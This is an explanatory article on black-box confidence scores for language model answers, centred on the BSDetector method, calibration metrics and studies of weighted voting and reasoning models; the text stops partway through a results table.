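# Black-box confidence scores for language models that grade their own answers and training data

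## Scoring an answer when only the model's text is visible

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a language model's output is to be correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording does little to help a reader tell them apart. A score is needed only when there is no answer key, which is the case for most questions people ask a model.

Confidence scores can help people decide which items to accept, check or discard when they don't know which are right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the usual things to do with a low-scoring answer: withhold it, check it against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model, or pass it to a human expert. Scores can also help developers who use language models as graders, which read answers and judge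 their quality. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that small and medium-sized companies widely rely on such graders when they build products. A developer with ten thousand grades may have time to check only a hundred, and scores can help choose which. Other developers fine-tune a model, which means they train an existing model further on examples of prompts and desired responses. Some of those responses are usually bad, and scores can help find them.

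### Black-box access and sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Those probabilities could serve as a confidence score, but many customers never see them. The large commercial providers sell access through an API, an interface that receives text from a customer's program and sends text back. Black-box access means using a model through this text alone, without seeing its token probabilities or internal states. Wang and Zhang point out that for many mainstream models, customers can only use confidence scores that work with black-box access.

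Token probabilities would be an awkward measure of confidence even if they were visible, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that is sure of the fact may still split its probability among the three phrasings, which makes each one look doubtful.

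What a black-box user can do is ask again. The choice of the next token involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of picking that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token: two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. An answer drawn with some randomness is called a sample. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) used temperature 0 to generate the answer they wanted to score and compared it with five samples drawn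 at temperature 1, the highest value OpenAI's API allowed at the time.

Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and two related parameters. A user-made table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows much the same for that company's reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Customers can still send a question five times and compare the results, but the provider controls the randomness, so they can't take one answer at temperature 0 and several samples at a higher temperature.

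### Two kinds of evidence

Agreement is the degree to which several samples give the same answer, or at least answers that do not contradict each other. It can indicate that an answer to a reasoning problem is correct, because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give the example of a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find the distance between the stops. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample subtracted both distances from 60 and got the correct answer, 25; another placed the second stop at mile 45 and also got 25. Mistakes can also produce matching answers, but the paper hypothesises that this happens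 less often. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share of samples that gave the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy.

Factual questions don't offer such a variety of routes to an answer, so they need a different argument. Chen and Mueller reason that a well-trained model should spread its probability over several answers when the question is vague or the fact was missing from its training data, so repeated sampling will produce different answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives some support for this, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. In base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, the share of samples with the most common meaning roughly matched how often that meaning was right, even in the small models. Later training into a chat assistant could break this match,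 and so could step-by-step reasoning. When base models reasoned step by step on maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, although well under 100% of the samples gave it. Commercial assistants have had that later training, so the agreement between their samples needs testing before anyone reads it as a probability.

Agreement also depends on how one compares the samples. A program can check numbers or multiple-choice letters for exact matches. For sentences, many methods use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model that estimates whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Wang and Zhang warn of errors in both directions. Two answers may be worded very differently without disagreeing about any fact, or be nearly identical except for the one date that matters.

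The other kind of evidence is the model's own report, which is either a stated confidence or a self-assessment. A stated confidence is a number that the model gives with its answer, such as "Confidence: 0.78". In a self-assessment, the user shows the model a question with an answer and asks whether the answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain. Either may be useful, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found signs of this. As models grew, they seemed to improve faster at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than at answering. Chen and Mueller add that a second look gives the model room for more reasoning. It may therefore catch a consistent error, a wrong answer that appears in all or most samples and that agreement between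 samples cannot reveal.

Models learn how to talk about confidence from their training, so a self-reported score may reflect that style more than any knowledge. When Chen and Mueller asked for ratings from 0 to 100, the replies were nearly always above 90. Agreement and self-report fail for partly different reasons, so several methods combine them into one score. Chen and Mueller's method, BSDetector, takes a weighted average. Combining them has limits because both signals come from the same model and, as Xie and colleagues note, carry its biases.

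### Ranking and calibration

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two standards for a confidence score. Relative confidence only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, while absolute confidence has to match the probability that an answer is correct.

The usual measure of the ordering is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a simple meaning. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. (Some papers multiply by 100.)

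Calibration is the match between scores and success rates, so that answers scored 0.8 turn out right 80% of the time. With $c$ for the score and $Y = 1$ for a correct answer, a perfectly calibrated score satisfies $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$ for every value $p$ that it takes. To measure the departure from this, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar score and compute the expected calibration error:

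$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf is the average score there. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between score and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score. ECE measures only calibration, whereas the Brier score also measures how well a method distinguishes likely successes from likely failures.

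Six invented answers show how far the two properties can diverge. The first score resembles the ratings above 90 that Chen and Mueller observed, and the second is 0.5 for every answer.

| Answer | Correct? | First score | Squared error | Constant score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 0.97 | 0.0009 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | yes | 0.96 | 0.0016 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
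| 4 | no | 0.94 | 0.8836 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | no | 0.93 | 0.8649 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | no | 0.92 | 0.8464 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

There are nine ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the first score ranks the correct answer higher in all nine, so its AUROC is 1. (If answers 3 and 4 traded scores, it would be 8/9, or 0.89.) But the score is very poorly calibrated. It averages 0.95 while only half the answers are right, so its ECE is 0.45 with all six answers in one bin. Its Brier score is 0.433. The constant score has an ECE of exactly 0, because half of the answers scored 0.5 are correct, and its Brier score of 0.25 is also better. However, it gives every answer the same score, so it can't help choose among them and its AUROC is 0.5.

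The ECE of 0.45 depends partly on the choice of bins. Putting the top three answers in one bin and the bottom three in another gives gaps of 0.03 and 0.93, for an ECE of 0.48. Small differences in ECE between papers mean little because, as Lin and colleagues caution, the number of bins and the way they are drawn can change which of two methods scores better on real data.

Which property matters depends on the decision. A reviewer with time to check three of the six answers needs only the ordering, because the three errors have the three lowest scores. A developer who wants to drop the worst tenth of a data set also needs only the ordering. So does someone picking the best of several candidate answers to one question, but then the ordering has to hold within that question, which a high AUROC computed across many questions does not guarantee.

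Calibration matters when someone acts on the value of the score itself. Suppose a check costs $1 and an undetected error costs $10. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%, which means any answer that scores below 0.9. All six answers score above 0.9, so the user checks none of them and loses $30 to three errors, when checking all six would have cost $6. A cut-off of 0.95 would have accepted exactly the three correct answers, but finding that cut-off requires some answers whose correctness is already known. Those labelled answers can also be used to map the scores onto realistic ones without changing their order. Such rescaling can't fix a bad order, so it makes sense to look at AUROC first.

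### What the model is asked to score

The simplest case is scoring an answer the model has just generated. The answer and the samples come from the same model, so agreement between them is easy to interpret. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had more trouble sorting their own answers into right and wrong than sorting those of smaller models. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the border of what it considers valid, or that the model may simply be overconfident about them.

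When a model grades an answer it didn't write, a confidence score can mean either the chance that the answer is correct or the chance that the grader's verdict is correct. A grader that marks an answer wrong with a confidence of 0.95 gives its verdict a high score and the answer a very low one. When Chen and Mueller apply their method to grading, they score the verdict. They measure agreement by running the grader several times on the same answer and checking whether the grade stays the same.

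A response already in a data set may come from a human annotator or from another model. A developer can still draw new samples from the model for the same prompt and compare them with the stored response, because an agreement score does not depend on who wrote the response. The score is harder to interpret, though, because a low one can mean that the stored response is wrong, that the model does not know the answer, or that the prompt allows many good responses and the samples happen to differ from this one. A developer who deletes every low-scoring example may therefore delete some of the examples the model could have learned the most from.

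### Origins in 2022

Voting, confidence in words and self-evaluation all entered the literature between March and July 2022. Wang and colleagues, at Google, wanted to improve answers rather than score them. Their self-consistency method draws 40 samples and returns the most common answer, which raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They mention agreement as a measure of uncertainty in only a few sentences, among their additional experiments. In May, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence next to each arithmetic answer, using the model's actual success rate on each type of problem as the target. After training on addition and subtraction, the model beat a constant score fitted to the training problems on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, with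 a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341. On multiplication and division it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153). In July, Kadavath and colleagues showed models of up to 52 billion parameters a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". A black-box user can't see token probabilities and has to rely on the model's verdict in text. In an early combination of sampling and self-evaluation, they also found that models evaluated short answers better after seeing five of their own samples.

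## BSDetector: agreement between samples plus the model's own verdict

BSDetector scores a language model's answer between 0 and 1 by combining its agreement with other sampled answers and the model's own judgment of whether it is right. The name refers to the "bad and speculative answers" it is meant to catch. The method needs no training and no access beyond the API, though the user must also run a small NLI model. Scoring one answer takes eight calls to the language model: one for the answer, five for samples to compare with it, and two to ask the model whether it is right. Chen and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, released BSDetector in 2023 and published a revised paper at the ACL conference in 2024. They also tested the score on grades given by GPT-4, and a later system called CLEAR uses it to clean fine-tuning data.

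### From a question to a score

The program sends the user's prompt to the model unchanged, at temperature 0. The reply is the reference answer $y$, which the user would have received anyway. The score applies only to this answer.

The program then draws five samples $y_1, \dots, y_5$ at temperature 1, with a prompt that tells the model to write a step-by-step analysis before its answer. Chen and Mueller used the prompt as well as the temperature to make the samples vary, because too high a temperature produces nonsense. They also tried adding made-up context and asking the model to answer as a particular persona, but the step-by-step request worked best.

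Next, the NLI model compares each sample with the reference answer and estimates the probability that the two contradict each other. The estimate can depend on which text comes first, so the program runs the comparison in both orders and averages the results. If $p(a,b)$ is the estimated probability of a contradiction when text $a$ comes before text $b$, the similarity between sample $i$ and the reference answer is

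$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - p(y_i, y)) + (1 - p(y, y_i))\bigr]$$

A sample can add detail or use other words and still score close to 1, as long as it doesn't contradict the reference answer. Chen and Mueller preferred checking for contradictions to measuring overall similarity, for example by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). An overall measure would also pick up the many differences between answers that have nothing to do with uncertainty.

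NLI models are less reliable on single words, which are common answers to closed questions. The method therefore adds a cruder check, $r_i$, which is 1 if the sample's answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 if not. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two, and the average over the five samples is the agreement score $O$:

$$o_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha) r_i, \qquad O = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} o_i$$

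Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the exact matching that Wang and colleagues used to count votes. The more a user trusts the NLI model on the kind of text being scored, the larger $\alpha$ should be.

The last two calls collect the self-assessment. In one, the model is given the question and the reference answer and chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "not sure". In the other, it is asked "Are you really sure the proposed answer is correct?" and chooses from the same options. Both prompts require an explanation before the choice, so the model can work through the problem again. The self-assessment score $S$ is the average of the two choices, with "correct" counted as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0.

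Chen and Mueller chose this three-option format because ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 nearly always came out above 90. Such ratings could still rank answers well, but the paper gives no AUROC for them, so it is unclear whether the three options do any better. Many answers will also tie, because with two questions $S$ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

A second weight, $\beta$, combines the two parts into the final score:

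$$C = \beta O + (1-\beta) S$$

The 2024 paper doesn't report the weights used for its results. Its first version, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model* (Chen and Mueller, August 2023), gave the NLI model a weight of 0.8 within the agreement score and self-assessment a weight of 0.3 in the final score. In the later notation, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.7$. The final score is therefore 56% NLI comparison, 14% exact matching and 30% the model's own verdict. CVS Health's open-source library, uqlm, uses the same weights by default in its version of the method, according to the documentation page *BS Detector*.

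### A worked example

Suppose four of the five samples give the same answer as the reference, and the NLI model sees almost no contradiction in them ($s = 0.95$, $r = 1$). The fifth gives a different answer ($s = 0.10$, $r = 0$). With $\alpha = 0.8$, each of the four matching samples contributes $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.96$, and the fifth contributes $0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.08$. The agreement score is

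$$O = \frac{4 \times 0.96 + 0.08}{5} = 0.784$$

Asked about the reference answer, the model first replies "correct" and then "not sure", so $S = (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. With $\beta = 0.7$ the final score is

$$C = 0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 0.75 \approx 0.774$$

The score of 0.774 is a weighted average of an NLI model's estimates, a count of matches and two multiple-choice replies. Nothing in this calculation makes it a probability. Checking whether 77% of answers with this score are right requires labelled data.

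The weights also limit how much the model's verdict can change the score. Chen and Mueller included self-assessment partly to catch errors that recur across samples. But if all five samples match the reference answer perfectly and the model grades it incorrect both times, the score is still $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.70$. The table compares this case with two answers that the model grades correct both times but that fewer samples match. It assumes an ideal NLI model, so $s$ is 1 for a matching sample and 0 for any other.

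| Matching samples | Model's two verdicts | $O$ | $S$ | $C$ at $\beta = 0.7$ | $C$ at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | incorrect, incorrect | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 5 | correct, correct | 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2 of 5 | correct, correct | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

At $\beta = 0.7$, the unanimous answer that the model rejects scores 0.70, about as high as an approved answer with three matching samples and well above one with two. With equal weights, it would score lowest of the three. A developer who discards everything below 0.5 would keep the rejected answer. A reviewer who starts from the bottom of a ranked list might still reach it early if most answers score 1.0, as an easy question with five matching samples and two approvals does.

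The 2024 paper's advice on setting $\beta$ contradicts its formula. It recommends a larger $\beta$ when one trusts the model's self-assessment more, but $\beta$ multiplies agreement, so a larger value gives self-assessment less weight. The first version gives the same advice with a formula that fits it, $C = (1-w)O + wS$ with $w = 0.3$. The weights were probably swapped when the notation changed, while the advice stayed the same.

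### How well the score ranked answers

Chen and Mueller tested the method on two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were current in 2023 and are far weaker than today's models. They used four public question sets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain grade-school maths problems, CSQA has multiple-choice common-sense questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions with open answers. TriviaQA's answer key doesn't list every acceptable wording, so Chen and Mueller also checked the models' answers to those questions by hand. The table gives the AUROC for each way of scoring the reference answers.

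| Model | Questions | BSDetector | Self-assessment alone | Sampling alone | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.660 | not available |
| | SVAMP | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.671 | not available |
| | CSQA | 0.769 | 0.506 | 0.583 | not available |
| | TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.655 | 0.689 | not available |
| Text-Davinci-003 | GSM8K | 0.867 | 0.521 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
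| | SVAMP | 0.936 | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.668 |
| | CSQA | 0.743 | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.828 | 0.653 | 0.769 | 0.708 |

BSDetector ranked answers best in all eight rows, often by a wide margin. On GSM8K, a randomly chosen right answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 66% for sampling and 83% for self-assessment. BSDetector also beat token probabilities wherever the API supplied them, so black-box access was not a disadvantage here. These results are AUROC values, which measure only the order of the scores. The paper presents them under the heading of calibration but reports neither ECE nor a Brier score.

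One reason for the gain may be that agreement breaks ties. If GPT-3.5 Turbo grades most of its answers correct both times, $S$ is 1 for all of those answers, right or wrong. Differences in agreement then rank them.

In the sampling column, the samples come from the plain prompt and only the NLI model compares them. BSDetector adds the step-by-step prompt, exact matching and self-assessment, so a reader can't attribute the jump from 0.660 to 0.951 to the model's verdict alone. The paper doesn't test a version that leaves out only the verdict, which would show how much those two extra calls contribute.

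In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) rebuilt the components of BSDetector and tested them on GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 1,000 questions from each of six sets and 15 samples per question. When Gemini judged its own answers to SVAMP problems, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The best measure of agreement reached 0.88 on the same answers. Their prompt asked for the verdict once and allowed no explanation. Chen and Mueller's two questions with explanations reached 0.839 on SVAMP with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 0.619 with Text-Davinci-003. The gap between Gemini's 0.51 and Chen and Mueller's results may come from the prompt, the model or both. A user who shortens the follow-up questions to save money can't assume that the published numbers will still apply.

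Bouchard and Chauhan also show that keeping only high-scoring answers can raise accuracy. Gemini correctly answered 28% of the questions from NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. Among the answers that scored above 0.6 on the best agreement measure, 63% were correct.

For longer texts the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Chen and Mueller applied BSDetector to a tool that drafts documents for lawyers. A reply that wrongly said the source document did not contain the requested information scored 0.04, while a usable draft of a contract clause scored 0.94. Chen and Mueller also report that surveyed users of a chat application found the scores helpful for spotting invented facts, but they give no figures.

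### What the parts contribute

To find out which parts matter, Chen and Mueller changed one thing at a time and measured the AUROC again on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Version | GSM8K | CSQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector as described | 0.951 | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.817 |
| Without the step-by-step prompt | 0.837 | 0.665 | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| Ten samples instead of five | 0.961 | 0.802 | 0.937 | 0.814 |
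| NLI model without exact matching | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.901 | 0.794 |
| Word overlap | 0.896 | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.650 |
| Embeddings | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.642 |

The step-by-step prompt made the largest difference on GSM8K. Without it, BSDetector's AUROC there was 0.837, barely above the 0.831 for self-assessment alone. Chen and Mueller attribute this to the greater variety of the samples the prompt produces. The samples may also have been better than the answer they were compared with. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 47% of the GSM8K problems right with the plain prompt and 71% when it reasoned step by step, so a plain answer that disagrees with several step-by-step ones is probably wrong. TriviaQA fits this explanation, since reasoning raised accuracy there by only two points and the prompt added only 0.025 to the AUROC. CSQA doesn't fit, because accuracy also rose by two points but the AUROC rose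 by 0.104, so variety or some other effect must have helped there.

If a model already reasons before it answers, the reference answer and the samples are equally careful, so the comparison loses any advantage that came from checking a quick answer against slower ones. The AUROC results don't cover this situation. In CVS Health's version, the answer and the samples can also both be quick, because they come from the same prompt. A user who sends a plain question gets step-by-step samples only if they ask for them in the prompt.

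Drawing ten samples instead of five helped a little on three of the four sets, most on CSQA, and made no real difference on TriviaQA. Chen and Mueller decided that this didn't justify doubling the sampling calls. They also write that plain sampling remained worse than BSDetector even with twice the samples, but the table they cite for this contains only BSDetector results.

The most surprising result in the comparison of similarity measures came from word overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It ignores meaning, but on CSQA it reached 0.857, far above BSDetector's 0.769. The options in CSQA are short and fixed, so two answers either name the same option or they don't, and counting shared words is enough to tell them apart. The authors also warn that NLI models are unreliable on short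 answers, yet $\alpha = 0.8$ gives the NLI model most of the weight. A much smaller $\alpha$ would probably have worked better for multiple-choice questions.

On TriviaQA the order was reversed, with word overlap at 0.650 and BSDetector at 0.817. Open answers can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer but share only one word out of six, for an overlap of 0.17.

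This doesn't always hold for trivia questions, though. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared ways of detecting errors in two 3-billion-parameter models, small enough to run on a user's device. On TriviaQA, a simple measure of shared word sequences reached an AUROC of 0.836 with Llama 3.2, compared with 0.723 for an NLI-based method. With Qwen2.5, the scores were 0.873 and 0.856. The models answered so few of the 200 questions correctly (12 and 5) that these differences could be chance. Still, the results suggest trying the simpler measure first when answers are short, and adding an NLI model only if it improves the ranking on a labelled sample.

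None of these experiments varied $\beta$, or the number and wording of the follow-up questions.

### Choosing the best of five answers

A program can use the scores to choose among several candidate answers, returning the one with the highest score, as well as to warn the user about a bad answer. Chen and Mueller generated five candidates for each question and compared them all with the same five step-by-step samples, so they didn't have to draw new samples for each candidate. They then asked the model the two follow-up questions about each one. In one of their examples, a tower of 32 blocks has 4 blue blocks and twice as many yellow ones, and the rest are red. The candidates for the number of red blocks were 24, 16 and 20. The right answer, 20, scored 0.929, and neither of the others scored above 0.41.

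The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with a single answer at temperature 0 and with the highest-scoring of five answers, first for the plain prompt and then for a step-by-step reasoning prompt.

| Questions | Plain: single answer | Plain: best of five | Step by step: single answer | Step by step: best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47% | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| CSQA | 72% | 73% | 74% | 76% |
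| SVAMP | 75% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| TriviaQA | 73% | 76% | 75% | 79% |

The 23-point gain on GSM8K is by far the largest, but most of it seems to come from step-by-step reasoning. BSDetector compares the plain candidates with step-by-step samples, so it favours candidates that agree with them. It reaches 70%, almost the same as the 71% a user could get from a single answer by adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The first version of the paper puts the cost of choosing among five candidates at ten times that of a single answer. The step-by-step columns better show what the choice itself contributes, which is a gain of 2 to 5 points.

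Choosing the answer with the highest confidence score also helps only when at least one candidate is correct. According to the paper's first version, this raised Text-Davinci-003's accuracy on GSM8K only from 12.5% to 16.8% with the plain prompt. A model that gets one problem in eight right will often produce five candidates that are all wrong.

### Comparison with a simple vote

The paper compares the answer BSDetector chooses with a single answer, but a natural alternative is a majority vote over the same samples, which needs no NLI model or follow-up questions. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues at Google, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K was 73.4% with a single answer at temperature 0 and 78.5% with the most common of eight answers. That five-point gain is larger than BSDetector's two. The studies used different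 prompts and numbers of samples, so this doesn't show that voting is better, but it does mean that BSDetector's gains are no evidence that it outperforms voting.

Votes are hard to count when the answers are sentences or lists, so the Google researchers put all the samples into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. On GSM8K this scored 77.8%, nearly as well as counting votes. On TruthfulQA, a set of open questions that tests truthfulness, it raised the share of truthful answers from Google's PaLM 2-L from 62.1% to 67.7%. The researchers used one extra call to the model and did not ask it whether any answer was right.

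BSDetector's choice is close to a vote among the samples. With an ideal NLI model and the weights above, each sample that supports a candidate adds 0.14 to its score. Self-assessment can separate two candidates by at most 0.30, when the model judges one correct twice and the other incorrect twice. That is enough to overturn a lead of two samples (0.28) but not three (0.42). BSDetector can improve on the vote only if the model's verdicts distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

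A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, as *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) explains with a thought experiment. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and a method scores every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and if half of the questions are easy, the AUROC is 0.95. But all answers to the same question have the same score, so the method is useless for choosing between them.

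Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often the right answer has the higher score when one right and one wrong answer to the same question are compared. They call this within-question discrimination. They also built a weighted vote, in which each sample counts according to its confidence. If sample $i$ has confidence $c_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. $T$ is not the sampling temperature here but a setting that controls how much confidence matters. A very large $T$ makes all the weights equal, which gives an ordinary vote. A very small $T$ gives all the weight to the single most confident sample.

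The researchers tried four confidence signals on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two broader sets of reasoning tasks. The last column below shows the average number of samples an ordinary vote needed to match a weighted vote over ten samples.

| Confidence signal | Black-box access enough? | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Samples needed by an ordinary vote |
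|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of 0 or 1 | yes | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | yes | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | no | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Probability of the verdict "1" | no | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The simple verdict had the best calibration but was the least useful for choosing between answers to the same question. Stated confidence was somewhat more useful, which favours the numerical scale that Chen and Mueller rejected. Both signals were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones within a question, and with ten samples they raised accuracy over an ordinary vote by only 0.2% and 0.4% in relative terms. The most useful signal was the probability that the model assigned to a favourable verdict, which a black-box user can't see. BSDetector's two verdicts with explanations may be more informative than a bare 0 or 1, but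 nobody has reported how well they separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

Even with access to a model's internal states, it is hard to tell which of its answers to a question is correct. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a simple classifier to predict from those states whether a reasoning model's answer to a factual question was correct. Its scores were far better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. But among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, and picking the answer with the highest score was about as accurate as a majority vote. The classifier had mostly learned which questions the model could answer, which helps in deciding when to trust the model but not in choosing among its answers.

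Newer results on weighted votes are less encouraging than those of Taubenfeld and colleagues. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting eight samples on eight open models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an ordinary vote. The weighted and ordinary votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Taubenfeld and colleagues found small gains averaged over thousands of questions, while Althoubi tested each combination separately on 83 to 500 questions, where a gain of half a percent would be hard to detect. Half of Althoubi's models also reasoned at length before answering, which leaves fewer errors for any vote to correct.

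In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how much a perfect choice among samples could improve on the majority vote, using three open reasoning models and 150 problems from recent maths competitions. The majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. A confidence score that always picked a correct answer when one was available would therefore gain only about nine percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in 43% of cases, so choosing a different sample could not have corrected the rest.

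Ma and Zhang then looked for new evidence that could overturn a wrong vote. Eight more answers from the same model rarely changed the result, and never did when at least seven of the eight had to agree on a different answer. They had more success when they had the model write eight programs to solve each problem, ran them, and replaced the vote if at least six agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and replaced no right ones, although it changed the vote on only a handful of problems.

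## Reasoning models: what a stated confidence adds to a second sample

BSDetector's published results come from models that answered immediately unless the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before each answer, so extra samples take far more compute. They may also help less, because one long run can already try several solutions and reject most of them. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each extra sample helps. It recommends drawing just two samples, having the model state a confidence with each, and combining that confidence with the agreement between the answers.

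### Three scores from the same samples

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Of the 17 tasks, three are in mathematics, eight in other sciences and technical subjects (STEM), and six in a group labelled humanities, which includes law and business. Most of the tasks use multiple-choice, exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers drew ten samples per question, and each response ended with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.

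To see how well the scores would work with fewer samples, they picked $K$ of the ten samples at random for every question, computed the scores and the AUROC, and repeated this many times. The average over these draws estimates the AUROC for $K$ samples, and the spread shows how much it depends on which samples are drawn.

The answer they score is the most common one among the $K$ samples, $\hat a$, and a random pick settles ties. If $n$ samples give that answer and $c_i$ is the stated confidence of sample $i$ divided by 100, the three scores are

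$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a} c_i, \qquad A = \frac{n}{K}, \qquad M = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)V$$

$V$ is the average confidence stated for the majority answer, $A$ is that answer's share of the vote, and $M$ is their weighted average, with equal weights ($\lambda = 0.5$) unless noted otherwise. $M$ has the same form as BSDetector's final score, but uses a stated confidence instead of the two verdicts and exact matching instead of the NLI model.

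### Two samples against eight

The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. The last three rows are single tasks: AIME (60 competition maths problems), law, and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Tasks | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 | Vote share, 2 | Vote share, 8 | Mix, 2 | Mix, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
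| STEM | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
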